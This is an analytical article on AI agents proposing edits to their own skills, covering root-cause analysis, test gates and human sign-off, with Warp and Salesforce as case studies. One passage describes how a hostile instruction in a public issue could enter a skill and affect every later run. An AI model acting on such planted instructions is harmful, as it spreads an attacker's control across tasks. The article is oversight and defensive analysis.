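# Root-cause analysis and human review of changes that AI agents propose to their own skills

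## Skills, patches and the points at which they are reviewed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over several steps, such as reading files, running commands and calling other software, and chooses each step based on earlier results. Many agents use skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that an agent loads when a task calls for them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presented the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and mentioned agents writing and editing skills on their own only as a hope for the future. Segner's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (August 2026) describes how Warp's agents for reviewing code and sorting bug reports each have a companion agent that proposes edits to their skills.

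Such an edit is often a few lines long, but it affects every later task that uses the skill. Somebody therefore has to establish why the original failure happened, test the edit, and decide whether to accept it. The examples come from five organisations: Warp, which makes a terminal and coding environment for developers; Salesforce, which sells business software; mabl, a software-testing company; Google; and Nous Research, the developer of Hermes Agent. They were chosen because they have published how their systems work, so they are not a representative sample. A company whose agents made their own skills worse has little reason to write about it. Most of the figures also come from the companies themselves.

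### How an agent finds and loads a skill

The format asks for very little. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, the public standard, a skill is a directory with at least one file, SKILL.md. That file opens with a name and a description of what the skill does and when to use it, and ordinary written instructions follow in whatever form the writer likes. Here is an invented example:

```
---
name: supplier-invoices
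description: Records supplier invoices in the payments ledger.
  Use when a PDF invoice arrives or the user asks to enter one.
---
1. Extract the text with scripts/extract.py.
2. Copy the supplier, the amount and the invoice date.
3. Set the due date 30 days after the invoice date.
4. If the amount differs from the purchase order, stop and ask.
```

At startup the agent puts the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the standing text that the model reads before any request. This takes about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a request seems to match a description, the agent reads that skill's entire SKILL.md file, so the standard recommends keeping the file under 5,000 tokens and 500 lines. The agent opens the skill's other files only as it needs them, and Anthropic points out that it can run a bundled script without reading it.

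This loading order matters in root-cause analysis. If the description is vague, the agent may never open the skill, so improving the instructions inside it won't help. If the fault is in extract.py, the model may never have seen the faulty lines.

Editing a skill changes later behaviour because the skill is part of the text the model reads. If someone changes step 3 to 60 days, the next run reads 60. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same from one task to the next. Experience therefore accumulates in the skill rather than in the weights (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Evolve Where It Matters*), and the model doesn't need retraining. However, a model can read an instruction and not follow it, so a correct edit doesn't guarantee correct behaviour.

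### One change from failure to rollback

Suppose a French supplier sends an invoice dated 03/04/2026, meaning 3 April. The agent records 4 March and adds 30 days. The ledger shows the bill as due on 3 April, the day the supplier issued it, and the firm pays a month early. A clerk spots the mistake and corrects the date.

The evidence for what happened is in the run record, the stored log of what an agent read, wrote and did during one task. A good record would contain the text that extract.py produced and the date the agent then entered. If the record shows only that the script ran, nobody can tell later whether the script or the model swapped the day and the month. An engineer retracing the run will notice at once that this information is missing, but an agent asked to explain the failure may guess.

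The early payment is the symptom, meaning the observable failure. Here a clerk noticed it. In other cases an error message or a failed check reveals the symptom, but many bad runs produce neither. The correction can also be wrong. Segner reports that Warp advises teams to assume some feedback will be wrong and to filter feedback by who gave it.

The proposer, which is the agent or part of an agent that writes the edit, next proposes a cause. It may be a different model from the one that uses the skill. Here it reads the run record and concludes that the skill fails to say whether the day or the month comes first. That is plausible, but extract.py may already have turned 03/04/2026 into "4 March 2026" before the model saw it, or the skill may have contained the right instruction and the agent ignored it. Tan and colleagues built their method around the distinction between wrong and ignored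 instructions, because a wrong instruction needs correcting, whereas an ignored one may only need to be easier to follow. Without knowing whether the run passed, a judge model marks each instruction as followed, not followed, or not covered because its situation never arose. At this stage, the person best placed to catch an error is one who checks the explanation against the run record.

The proposer then writes a skill patch, a proposed edit to an existing skill, shown as lines added and removed. An invented one of three lines:

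```
-2. Copy the supplier, the amount and the invoice date.
+2. Copy the supplier, the amount and the invoice date.
+   Read numeric dates as day first, then month.
```

A patch can be too narrow, too broad, or in the wrong file. Software can guard against the last problem by limiting the write scope, the set of files that the proposer is allowed to change. For instance, Warp's *Build a self-improving agent* lets the proposer edit only a single repository-specific skill, not the shared one. A person has to read the new text to judge whether it is good.

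Many systems require a skill patch to pass a test gate before it reaches that reader. The gate is an automatic check that usually compares the agent's results with and without the patch. For the invoice skill, this could mean running both versions on 50 old invoices whose correct entries the firm already knows. Some of them should be held-out tasks, which the proposer did not see when it wrote the patch, since otherwise the patch may merely fit the examples. *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* (2026) identifies this as the hard part.

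The paper argues that agents produce changes easily, but that it is hard to know which change helped, because an apparent gain can come from measurement noise or from an edit that overfits the tasks it was based on.

Aggregate scores may also obscure differences between failures that need different repairs, as Zhao (2026) warns in *Predict Before You Modify*. If the date patch fixes twelve French invoices and breaks four American ones, the total number of correct invoices still rises by eight. When a model does the grading, its grades may also be wrong. *How a Biased Judge Silently Disables Skill Retirement in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) suggests a low-effort check before deployment, in which the operator plants known defects and sees how the judge treats them.

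Sign-off is a person's decision to accept a skill patch, and the patch does not take effect without it. In a company, sign-off often happens through a pull request, a proposed change to a shared repository that people can comment on and approve before anyone merges it. The danger is that the reviewer reads a sensible three-line patch and a fluent explanation, then approves the patch without opening the run record. Some systems do not require sign-off. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, Hermes Agent writes to its skills freely unless the user turns on an approval setting.

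After sign-off, every run of the invoice skill reads the new line. Suppose an American supplier sends an invoice dated 04/05/2026, meaning 5 April. The old skill produced the right date, but the new one produces 4 May, so the firm pays 29 days late. This is a regression, meaning that something that worked before the change now works worse, and the supplier may well be the first to notice. Drift, in which a skill changes gradually over many patches that each look acceptable alone, is harder to see. A reviewer might notice it by rerunning old tests or comparing the current skill with last year's, but not by looking only at the latest patch.

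The last resort is rollback, which restores a skill to an earlier version. This takes seconds for a text file under version control, but it does not reverse actions already taken, such as a payment. It also helps only if someone can tell which patch did the damage, which is easier when each patch has a written reason. The system of Tan and colleagues stores a hypothesis about the failure and a prediction of the edit's effect with every edit, compares them with the next run, and can then retract an edit that did not work.

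### What counts as a root cause

Root-cause analysis establishes why a symptom occurred, so that the change addresses the cause. Investigators of industrial accidents developed it, and hospitals later adopted it. NASA wrote unusually exact definitions in its *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) because its staff were using the term in different ways. A proximate cause is an event or condition that occurred immediately before the undesired outcome and directly produced it, and whose removal would have prevented it. A root cause is one of multiple factors that contributed to or created the proximate cause, and its removal would also have prevented the outcome.

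To find root causes, investigators state the outcome, collect facts, and draw a tree with the outcome at the top and every event, condition and failed safeguard that might have produced it underneath. They ask why each of these occurred, then ask the same of each answer. They strike out any item whose correction would not have prevented the outcome. They stop when they reach organisational factors or a problem they cannot correct, or when they run out of data. In NASA's example, the lights go out because a fuse blew, the fuse blew because a wire shorted, and the wire shorted because the maintenance budget was too small. Even if the fuse or the wire is replaced, other systems can still fail from lack of maintenance.

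Even organisations that have written manuals on root-cause analysis can be tempted to stop too early. NASA administrator Jared Isaacman, quoted in Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, said that earlier inquiries into thruster trouble on Boeing's Starliner spacecraft "stopped short of the proximate or the direct cause", applied a fix, or accepted an unexplained anomaly. A skill patch that removes an error message, with no explanation of why it appeared, would be the same kind of repair.

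The physician Richard Cook objects to the idea of a root cause in *How Complex Systems Fail*, a treatise of 18 points revised in April 2000. He argues that hospitals, power plants and transport networks have many layers of defence, so an accident requires several faults at once, each necessary but none sufficient alone. Cook calls it "fundamentally wrong" to single out one fault as the root cause, and says that doing so reflects a social need to blame something specific. He adds that hindsight distorts the inquiry, because warning signs seem more obvious to people who know the outcome than they were at the time. Kitchen Soap's *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) applied the argument to outages in software operations.

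PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis* (2019), a primer from a US government patient-safety site, describes a patient who underwent a heart procedure meant for someone with a similar name. Investigators found 17 distinct errors, though it would have been easy to blame the nurse who sent the patient without a consent form. The *System-Focused Event Investigation and Analysis Guide*, from the same government agency, has since replaced the term "root causes" with "contributing factors".

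Four things contributed to the invoice being paid early. The supplier wrote an ambiguous date, the skill didn't specify the date order, the ledger accepted a bill due on the day of issue, and nobody checked the payment before it went out. If any one of these had been different, the firm might have paid a month later.

The objection weakens the practice less than it first appears to, because NASA's definition already expects several root causes. It is a stronger objection to an agent repairing its own skill, because a proposer that can edit only the skill has every reason to find the cause there, even if a date check in the ledger might protect the firm better. PSNet also lists reliance on weak remedies, such as education and the enforcement of existing policies, among the reasons for disappointing results from root-cause analysis in hospitals. A line added to a skill seems similar to these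 remedies, because it tells the agent what to do and relies on the agent to do it. The hospital evidence is mixed, however. A 2013 study of US Veterans Affairs facilities found fewer adverse events where staff carried out more root-cause analyses, though this is a correlation and may reflect better-run hospitals.

It makes sense to call something a root cause of a skill failure if correcting it would have prevented the failure. The same failure may have other root causes outside the skill.

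### What the reviewer has to decide

A person looking at the date patch faces three separate questions, and different evidence settles each.

A reviewer can check the diagnosis against the run record. If extract.py returned "03/04/2026", the proposer's explanation remains possible. If it returned "4 March 2026", the date was unambiguous, and the skill's failure to specify a date order did not contribute to the error.

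Reviewers also need to check whether the patch addresses the diagnosed cause, since even a correct diagnosis can lead to a useless edit, such as one that the agent skips or reads too late. Rereading the patch is not enough to check this. Someone has to run the agent on the French invoice with the new line in place, preferably several times, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

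To find out whether the patch harms anything else, the reviewer needs to see how the patched skill handles the American invoices and any other work that the skill handled properly before. Success on the task that originally failed cannot show this, however often it is repeated.

A patch can pass its test gate even when the diagnosis behind it is false, so it is easy to mistake a pass for confirmation of the diagnosis. Suppose the script was at fault, but the new line happens to make the model compare the script's dates with the original PDF. Results improve, nothing else breaks, and the patch passes. The script would still be faulty, and any other skill that calls it would keep receiving the wrong dates. Tan and colleagues caution their diagnosing agent about a related mistake, which is to assume that an agent's compliance with an edited instruction by itself confirms the explanation behind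 the edit.

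## Warp: skill edits drawn from maintainers' corrections

Warp built its improvement loop after its own engineers complained that a code review agent left noisy, low-quality comments on their pull requests. The team first rewrote the agent's prompt by hand after bad reviews, which helped but didn't scale. Segner reports that the team eventually traced the problem to feedback being lost at the end of each session, so correcting one review didn't improve the next one.

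Warp's solution uses two skills. The base agent follows a base skill, which contains the instructions for the job. A separate agent, the proposer, follows an improver skill. It runs on a schedule, gathers people's responses to the base agent's work, and opens a pull request with a small edit to the base skill.

Warp's guide applies the design to triage, the sorting of new issues (bug reports and feature requests) on GitHub. The improver looks for corrections by maintainers, the people responsible for the repository, such as changing a label the agent applied, reopening an issue it closed, or explaining in a comment why its assessment was wrong. For each correction, the improver has to note what the agent did and what the maintainer did instead, work out why the agent would have made that mistake, and find a principle that would prevent similar ones. Warp suggests running the improver weekly,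 but *How to build a self-improvement loop for your Skills*, by Warp's founder, Zach Lloyd, describes a daily run.

### The missed "ready to spec" label

On 13 May 2026, Lloyd demonstrated the loop in a demo repository at the webinar that Segner's article is based on. A Warp employee named Ben had filed an issue because the software showed a raw HTTP response instead of a friendly error message. The issue triggered the triage agent, which posted an analysis with a likely root cause, the related files and a suggested direction for the fix. The agent did not apply "ready to spec", the label that tells contributors they can start writing product and technical specifications. Ben commented on the issue that he expected the label "since the design requirements are clearly defined".

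Lloyd then started the improver by hand. According to the webinar transcript, the improver logged in to GitHub, ran its skill's Python script to pull recent issues, wrote a summary of them to a file, and read the file back. It reported clear evidence from three comments, all by Ben. It then edited the triage skill and opened a pull request that described the comments behind the change. The new instruction was to apply "ready to spec" when an issue describes a real problem, even if nobody has settled the exact interface. Lloyd said the edit had extracted "basically the right signal" and that he would approve and merge it. He did not merge it during the demo or run triage again with the new instruction.

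Ben wanted the "ready to spec" label because the requirements were clear, but the proposed instruction applies it when the interface is still undefined. Both can be true of one issue, since the need for a friendly error message may be obvious while its design remains open. The edit also fits the definition in Warp's repository, where the label means the design is open for contributors to work out. The improver may have inferred what Ben meant from the label definitions or his other comments, or it may have misread him and happened to write a nearly correct instruction. A reviewer would notice the changed reason only by comparing the patch with his comment.

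### How much one comment can establish

Root-cause analysis happens in this process only when the improver works out why the triage agent made the mistake. The script just collects symptoms, and the edit is the fix.

Ben's comment is good evidence of what the label should have been, because maintainers decide what their labels mean, but poor evidence of why the agent left it off. The skill might have lacked a clear definition of "ready to spec", or the agent might have ignored the definition, or applied it and judged the requirements too vague. The triage agent's run record could help distinguish these causes, but the steps Lloyd narrated did not include opening it. The improver worked from the issues and their comments. In Lloyd's written account, the scheduled agent pulls records of every triage run, which would give it more evidence of the cause if those records include what the triage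 agent read.

Three comments by one person add little on this point. They may show that Ben holds a consistent view of the label, but they need not contain any information about what the agent did internally. Lloyd acknowledged the small sample and said he had told the improver to generalise from few examples because this was a demo. He also warned that too little feedback leads to worse generalisation, though he thinks a few detailed comments from a senior engineer can be enough. That seems right for conventions that only the team knows, but such comments don't help much with diagnosis. Salesforce's *Closing the Loop*, by contrast, describes a first cycle that drew three recurring patterns from reviewers' comments on five pull requests.

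The skill that Warp shares across repositories shows how a plausible diagnosis could be wrong. Killer-Skills' *triage-issue*, a third-party copy from about 1 May 2026, bans the agent from applying "ready-to-spec" or "ready-to-implement" because Warp reserves both labels for human maintainers. An agent using this skill that omitted "ready to spec" would have followed its instructions. The cause of Ben's complaint would then be a policy, which Warp could choose to keep or change. The demo took place in a separate repository, so its skill may not have contained the ban.

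Under the same shared skill, the triage agent must not treat a reporter's diagnosis of a bug as a confirmed root cause, and must state low confidence when the evidence is weak. The starter version of the improver skill in Warp's guide has no equivalent warning about explanations of the agent's own mistakes, though one would be easy to add.

### What the improver may edit

In the demo, the improver edited the triage skill directly. Warp's guide instead splits the triage instructions between a shared skill, triage-issue, and a companion skill, triage-issue-local, which holds guidance for one repository. The improver may change only the companion.

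The shared skill also limits what a companion can do. A companion can add labels, suggest questions for particular kinds of report, describe recurring types of issue, set defaults for reproducing bugs, and list known clusters of duplicates. It cannot change the agent's output format, the rules on reserved labels, or the rule that the agent must treat issue text as untrusted. This last restriction matters because anyone can write an issue on a public repository. If a hostile instruction in an issue got into a skill, it would affect every later run, when it might otherwise affect only one.

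Because of its narrow write scope, the improver can only work around a fault in the shared skill by editing the companion, and the resulting instructions may contradict each other. Warp's files appear to contain such a contradiction. A copy of *triage-issue-local* tells the agent to evaluate "ready-to-implement" during triage, and to consider "ready-to-spec" for bugs that need product or design decisions, but the shared skill forbids the agent to apply either label. The copies may date from different days, so Warp may have reconciled the two files since, and a person rather than the improver may have written the conflicting lines. Still, a reviewer who reads only a patch to the companion could easily approve an instruction that the shared skill overrules.

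It is also unclear how firmly Warp enforces the write scope. In the guide's starter version, a sentence in the improver skill sets the scope, and a model can disregard it. Warp refers readers to its full implementation for further restrictions on what the improver can write, but reviewers are still supposed to check that its edits stay within scope.

### The questions for the reviewer

Warp tells reviewers to ask three questions about each proposed change:

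- Does the principle generalise correctly, or is it another specific rule in disguise?
- Does the change stay within the companion skill?
- Does it improve the agent's reasoning, or does it only patch one edge case?

They should merge the pull request if the improvement is sound, and close it if the proposal is too narrow or incorrect.

These questions help a reviewer judge the text of a patch, but they don't cover whether the improver found the real cause or how the new instruction affects issues the agent already handled well. A reviewer could answer all three without opening the original issue. jc-aiwiki, a third-party summary of a talk by Warp's head of developer experience, puts the review time for another Warp agent's skill edits at about 60 seconds, because each patch is a few lines of English. That is enough time to read the patch but probably not to check the diagnosis, even before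 the number of proposals grows.

The guide's triage loop has no test gate either, though Warp recommends one where a team can verify the output. Lloyd gave the example of a diagram renderer. An agent first produced a large set of reference images with an existing tool, then repeatedly compared its own images with them and fixed the differences. Triage has no reference answers of that quality, but a team could test a patch on past issues, using the maintainers' final labels. Some of those labels would be wrong, since a maintainer who leaves a label alone may never have looked at it. The comparison would still show whether a patch meant to fix one missing label had also added that label to 20 other issues.

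### Principles or rules

Warp wants the improver to write principles, meaning durable ideas about a class of situations. Its example is that a bug report should contain enough context for a new contributor to reproduce the problem. Warp argues that rules fail in cases their author did not anticipate, and that long lists of them are hard to maintain. It also advises explaining the reason for an instruction so the agent can apply the instruction to unfamiliar cases.

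The best support for this comes from Buzz, a Warp agent that drafts replies to mentions of the company on social media. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the talk, Buzz began with a long checklist, and its replies sounded robotic and broke down in new situations. When the team rewrote the checklist as principles, the skill shrank to about a fifth of its length and the output improved. But when Buzz revised its own instructions in response to feedback, it went back to narrow rules, such as never mentioning pricing in the first line of a reply to someone venting about the product. The team had to write a separate skill to teach it to generalise. This is a company's account of its own agent and includes no measurements, but it suggests that a proposer without such guidance may overfit to single corrections.

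A principle applies to more cases than a rule does, so a mistaken principle does more damage. In Lloyd's written example, the agent labels a feature request "ready to implement", and he changes the label to "needs info" because it is unclear whether the feature should come with a setting. A proposer could draw lessons of very different breadth from that one correction. These are invented:

```
Narrow: If a feature request may need a new setting, apply needs-info.
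Broader: If a product decision is still open, do not apply
         ready-to-implement.
Broadest: When in doubt, apply needs-info.
```

The narrow version would miss a request with an undecided keyboard shortcut. The broader and broadest versions would both catch it, but the broadest would also delay many issues that contributors could have started on. The broader one seems to be what Lloyd meant, but all three are consistent with the correction, so a reviewer can't tell which to accept from the correction alone.

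The edit from the demo is also broad. Lloyd described it as telling the agent to apply labels more aggressively. Many feature requests describe a real problem without settling how the interface should work, including requests that Warp may not want to pursue. If the agent labelled those "ready to spec", contributors could spend days specifying features that the company would reject. In late April 2026, the label could also trigger a workflow in which an agent drafted the specification, according to Warp's repository documentation.

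An error in a broad edit shows up sooner than one in a narrow edit because it affects more issues. A bad rule about an unusual case might go unnoticed in a skill for months. It still seems sensible to match the breadth of an edit to the evidence for it, starting with a narrow instruction after one comment and widening it when corrections on different kinds of issue support the same change. To do this, Warp's reviewers would have to depart from their own checklist, which gives narrowness as a reason to close a proposal.

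Some knowledge is also better written as rules than as principles. An agent couldn't work out from a principle that problems with MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools, get the label "area:mcp". Warp's companion skill consists largely of such rules. It maps each part of the product to a label, limits the agent to two follow-up questions, and, in another copy, tells it to send billing complaints to the support team. Even Lloyd's example of useful feedback on a code review, that a certain type of global variable follows a particular naming convention, is a rule. Principles seem most useful where the agent has to use judgement, such as when deciding whether a report is complete.

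### When the feedback is wrong

Besides filtering feedback by who gave it, Warp advises teams to give the improver enough context to check a comment before accepting it, and to have a person review either the feedback or the final edit. When the output can't be verified automatically, Warp recommends taking feedback only from domain experts. At the webinar, Lloyd suggested giving senior engineers more weight than junior ones and collecting more feedback, but warned that some of it will be contradictory. His co-presenter, Carly Ryan of Anthropic, said her company had no perfect solution either.

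Filtering comments by who wrote them protects against people who don't know the codebase, but it does little when an expert gives the right correction with a loosely worded reason, as Ben may have done. The person who approves the edit can catch this if someone else wrote the comment. Warp's workflow settings let a team name the reviewers for these pull requests, so a team could require a review from a different maintainer.

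### Results

Warp has not published any measurements of the loop's effect, and its accounts don't include the number of proposed skill edits that maintainers merged, changed or closed. Lloyd said at the webinar that Warp uses the process on its open-source repository, with hundreds of contributors and thousands of code reviews.

Public records raise some doubt about how long the loop had been running there. sebryu's *ci* (2026) reports that the three weekly workflows for updating the triage, code-review and duplicate-detection skills had never run for Warp's main repository. An outside contributor opened this pull request on 1 May, and a Warp maintainer merged it. The workflows could not have run by then anyway, because the day before, Warp had deleted the files they depended on. sebryu's *Partial revert of #400* (2026) proposed restoring those files, and the maintainer replied that most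 of the removals were intentional. These records cover only GitHub's scheduling system. Warp may have run the improvers through Oz, its platform for cloud agents, as Lloyd did in the demo 12 days later.

Lloyd said at the webinar that Warp tracks figures such as the time to merge a pull request, the number of contributors who get changes merged, and costs. For now, people use these figures to try to judge whether the agents are making progress. He would like to feed them into the improvers but said that Warp was not yet doing so. A faster merge time would be hard to attribute to the skill edits, because Warp had also recently opened its code to outside contributors and was moving its automation to a new system.

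## Salesforce: limits, tests and a draft for human review

Warp leaves people to judge how much feedback justifies an edit and how large the edit should be. Salesforce sets numerical limits on both, and it tests each edit before a reviewer sees it. Salesforce's system also edits an unusual kind of skill, one used to write other skills.

Salesforce built this skill, creating-sf-skill, because reviewers kept making the same comments. The first pull request for a new skill took three days to merge and drew 12 comments on structure and six on conventions. The next contributor ran into the same 12 problems. Engineers put the reviewers' usual demands into creating-sf-skill, which the company calls a generator. A contributor says what a skill should do, and the generator writes the skill's whole directory.

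One of those demands is that a skill state which requests it does not cover. The *generating-mermaid-diagrams* skill in Salesforce's public library handles diagrams written as text and directs requests for rendered images to a different skill. Its name follows the convention of starting with an "-ing" verb. By Salesforce's account, the generator cut the time to merge from three days to two. Reviewers' comments moved from basic structure to subtler matters, such as whether a new skill would match the same requests as an existing one.

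An error in the generator can spread further than an error in Warp's triage skill, because it can end up in every new skill and then in every task that uses one.

### From reviewers' comments to a draft

The improvement loop is scheduled weekly but runs only if contributors have merged at least 15 pull requests that create skills and no earlier pull request from the loop is still open. Salesforce set the 15-pull-request minimum to keep the loop from overfitting to one reviewer's style. The minimum only partly prevents this, since one reviewer could have commented on all 15. Counting how many different reviewers made each complaint would address the problem more directly.

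The second condition keeps unreviewed drafts from piling up and ensures that the loop always edits a version people have accepted. But the loop will stop if nobody reviews a draft.

When both conditions hold, the workflow collects reviewers' comments on particular lines and discards replies from authors, bots and automated checks. A model then groups comments that make the same point and ranks each group by its frequency multiplied by its severity. Suppose severity runs from 1 to 5. A badly formatted name flagged in eight pull requests, with a severity of 1, would score 8. An instruction that could delete customer records, flagged once with a severity of 5, would score 5 and rank lower. Salesforce also mentions a frequency threshold, so the second problem might not qualify. Excluding it is defensible in a system meant to fix recurring faults, because the one dangerous skill was already fixed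 after the reviewer's comment. Still, a person should probably check whether the generator could write the same instruction again.

For each pattern, the system checks whether the generator already has a rule on the subject. An editing agent then changes the generator's files, with a limit of five improvements and 100 changed lines per run. These caps reduce the damage from a bad run and keep the draft short enough to read, but a small edit can still have a large effect. For example, changing one line in the list of permitted fields could alter every skill the generator writes from then on.

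The edited generator then goes through three tiers of tests, and any regression ends the run. If it passes, the workflow opens a draft pull request that refers to the pull requests that led to the changes. A reviewer can open the original comments and check whether they support the new rule. This comparison would have revealed the changed reason in Warp's demo. The reviewer may have to do this for five edits at once. Salesforce doesn't describe testing the edits separately, so one harmful edit could block four good ones, or pass because the others raised the scores.

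### What a frequent comment is evidence of

A complaint that recurs across many pull requests is better evidence than Ben's three comments on a label in Warp's demo, because it is less likely to come from one odd task. It also suggests a shared source. If ten people used the generator and all ten skills lack a section on scope, the generator probably omitted it, since ten people are unlikely to have deleted it independently.

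Frequency is much weaker evidence of why the generator omitted the section. Its instructions may not cover scope, or they may cover it in a file that the model didn't open. The generator also might not be at fault, because some of the skills may be handwritten. Salesforce counts pull requests that create skills but doesn't say that the generator wrote all of those skills, and a comment on a handwritten skill is no evidence about the generator. Comparing complaints about generated and handwritten skills would help show whether the generator is the cause.

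The count depends on a model's judgement. If the model groups "this description is vague" with "this description is too long", two rare complaints may look like one frequent pattern, and the obvious fix for one would make the other worse.

Checking for an existing rule separates a missing rule from an ignored one. The method of Tan and colleagues looks at what the agent did in a run, but Salesforce's description of the loop has no step in which the editing agent opens the generator's run records. The editing agent can therefore confirm that a rule exists without finding out whether the model read it.

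This gap does little harm for simple conventions. A clear instruction to include a scope section, for example, will probably help whatever the original cause was. The gap matters more when a reviewer complains that two skills compete for the same requests, since the older skill's description may be at fault and editing the generator won't fix it. Salesforce describes a more ambitious goal for its customer-facing agents, in which an agent would diagnose root causes and test several possible fixes in simulation. It doesn't report comparing fixes this way in the skill loop.

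### What the three test tiers can detect

The first tier tests whether an agent opens a generated skill at the right times. Salesforce gives 20 queries, ten that should activate the skill and ten that should not, to separate agents running Claude Sonnet. The agents also have access to more than 80 other skills. This number is realistic, since Salesforce (2026) said in June that its public library had more than 60 skills.

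This tier is good at catching a vague description, which leaves the skill unused, and an overly broad one, which triggers the skill on requests meant for another. But if each of the ten negative queries targets one neighbouring skill, about 70 of the 80 competing skills remain untested. The tier also doesn't test the instructions inside the skill. With 20 queries, one changed answer moves the score by five percentage points, so a change of that size may be due to chance.

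The second tier is a script with 21 mechanical rules. Among other things, it checks that the name consists of lower-case words joined by hyphens, that the description is an acceptable length, and that the skill doesn't conflict with another one. The same script can block any contributor's pull request. A further check requires SKILL.md to mention every file in the skill's subdirectories, since an agent is unlikely to open a file that isn't mentioned there.

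It makes sense to use a script wherever a requirement is this definite, because a script gives the same verdict every time and needs almost no compute. It cannot check whether an instruction is true, so the invoice skill from earlier would pass with a payment term of 30 days or 300. A script can also become outdated when a convention changes. Salesforce's *platform-environment-validate* (2026), a skill added to the public library in August, doesn't have an "-ing" name. The company may have dropped that convention or never applied it to this kind of skill, and the public library may not be the one that the loop serves. If the convention did change, the old script would reject correct names until someone updated it.

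In the third tier, models grade each generated SKILL.md against a rubric. They can detect an ambiguous constraint or a missing explanation, which a script can't. They are less reliable at checking facts that the text doesn't contain, such as whether a command still works or a business rule is current, so they may give a well-written false instruction a good grade.

The three tiers, as Salesforce describes them, test whether the agent opens the generated skill, whether its format is valid and whether it reads well. None of them has an agent carry out a task with the skill and checks the result. That fits the comments the loop learns from, which are mostly about structure and conventions, but it leaves a large gap, because a skill could pass all three tiers and still give bad instructions. Running a handful of generated skills on real tasks with known answers would be slower, but it would test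 whether the skills help agents do those tasks correctly.

### Seven cycles

Salesforce reports that the loop changed the generator in two of its first six cycles, and that three of the other four stopped at the entry check for lack of new signal. It describes edits in cycles 1 and 6, so the cycles without changes must have been 2 to 5.

| Cycle | What the loop found | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
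| 1 | Three frequent patterns from five pull requests | Gaps in SKILL.md: missing scope rules, fixed repository names and wording tied to one tool |
| 2 to 5 | Three stopped at the entry check; Salesforce gives no separate reason for the fourth | Nothing |
| 6 | Less severe patterns | Three reference files, but not SKILL.md |
| 7 | 10 patterns in 34 pull requests | Five improvements, including the rules on valid header fields |

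The order of events in the first six cycles doesn't fit well with Salesforce's description of them as convergence. Salesforce says early cycles made significant changes, later ones made refinements, and runs eventually stopped because the system was running out of things to fix. But the stopped runs came between the two cycles that made changes, and the system still found things to edit in the sixth cycle.

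The stopped runs are weak evidence. The entry check counts merged pull requests, not complaints. If contributors merged only 12 new skills, the run would stop even if reviewers had found serious faults in every one. The three cycles may have stopped because people were writing fewer skills, or because an earlier draft was still waiting for a reviewer.

The change in content is better evidence that the cycle 1 edits worked. Cycle 1 dealt with basic gaps in the main file, whereas cycle 6 dealt with smaller points, such as keeping notes for maintainers out of SKILL.md and checking that a skill exists before referring to it. But this compares only two cycles, and Salesforce doesn't report how often reviewers repeated each of the three original complaints afterwards.

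Cycle 7 followed a change in the conventions for the SKILL.md header that made some fields obsolete. The generator kept using them, and reviewers pointed out the same outdated guidance on five pull requests. The loop connected their comments and proposed a correction to the generator's own reference on valid fields. The reviewers had already noticed the problem, although Salesforce writes that "no one noticed the drift, but the system did".

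This success is probably the best evidence for the loop. It also suggests that the mechanical rules were out of date. If the script had rejected the obsolete fields, contributors would have had to remove them before merging, and reviewers would have had little reason to mention them. It would be more reliable for whoever changes a convention to update the script and the generator at the same time, and to use the loop to catch anything they miss.

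In cycle 7, the loop found ten patterns and applied five, which is the cap. Salesforce doesn't explain what happened to the other five. If the cap excluded them, the generator still had known faults after the cycle, and fixing them had to wait for a later cycle with at least 15 pull requests. Such surges in patterns may be common, because Salesforce says the loop settles only while standards are stable, and its product documentation, *Skills*, warns users that the names, file paths and internal structure of the built-in skills change frequently.

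### Better skills or less careful reviewers

Salesforce measures the loop by how often reviewers repeat a complaint. If a comment appears in five pull requests in one period and none in the next, the company concludes that the generator has learned to avoid the problem. But comments would also stop if the team gave up reading pull requests, and any system that changes only in response to comments would stop changing in either case.

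There is some reason to worry about this at Salesforce in particular. Six months before the company described the loop, Appajodu and Boyapati reported in *Scaling Code Reviews* that Salesforce's code volume had grown by about 30% and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 changed lines. Review time for the largest pull requests had levelled off or even fallen, which they took as a sign that reviewers were "no longer meaningfully engaging with changes". The pressure has since grown, with Salesforce (2026) reporting in September that its developers merged 88.1% more pull requests each in July than a year earlier.

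These figures cover the whole company. Skill pull requests are mostly prose and may be much shorter, so reviewers may still read them properly. Cycle 7 supports this, at least for the header, which reviewers see first. The Decoder's *Salesforce claims AI agents cut a 231 day migration to 13 days* reports that production incidents across Salesforce also fell by 5% as merges rose, and adds that nobody outside the company can verify its productivity figures. But a badly written skill might never cause a recorded incident.

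A lack of review comments can be weak evidence that a change is sound. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 16% of pull requests received substantive comments before the company put an AI reviewer on nearly every one, and 54% did afterwards. This is a product announcement, and some of the additional comments may have been unhelpful. Still, some of the 84% that had received no substantive comments probably contained something worth commenting on.

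Salesforce's own review bot could also explain a fall in comments. The bot reviews every skill pull request, and the loop ignores bot comments. If the bot flags a missing scope section and the contributor adds it before a colleague looks, no human comment will appear. The generator will keep leaving the section out, but by Salesforce's measure it will have learned to include it.

A few more measurements would separate these explanations. The Claude Code team at Anthropic also tracks human comments and tries to reduce the time people spend on review, but it watches the rates of reverted changes and incidents too. Wang (2026) writes in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that if those rates rise, the team has only moved the work. Salesforce could similarly count later corrections to merged skills. It could also have reviewers compare skills from the old and new generators without knowing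 which is which, or plant a known fault in a few drafts to see whether anyone objects.

Salesforce acknowledges that the method fails where reviewers approve pull requests without reading them, because there is nothing to learn from. It says other teams should check for this before they copy the loop. Salesforce's own results also depend on its reviewers reading the pull requests.

### Merging without a human reviewer

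Salesforce eventually wants skill pull requests to merge without a human reviewer, but its main skills directory still requires one. Changes to evaluation datasets, plugin skills, and bot configuration files, which it considers low-risk, can already merge without one. These changes must pass the automated checks and the bot's review, and the author must resolve any comments. This departs from the general rule in Salesforce's *The AI Native Engineer* that every pull request at the company requires human review.

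The exemption for plugin skills is surprising. Salesforce doesn't explain why a wrong instruction in a plugin skill would do less damage than one in a skill in the main directory. Perhaps fewer people use plugin skills.

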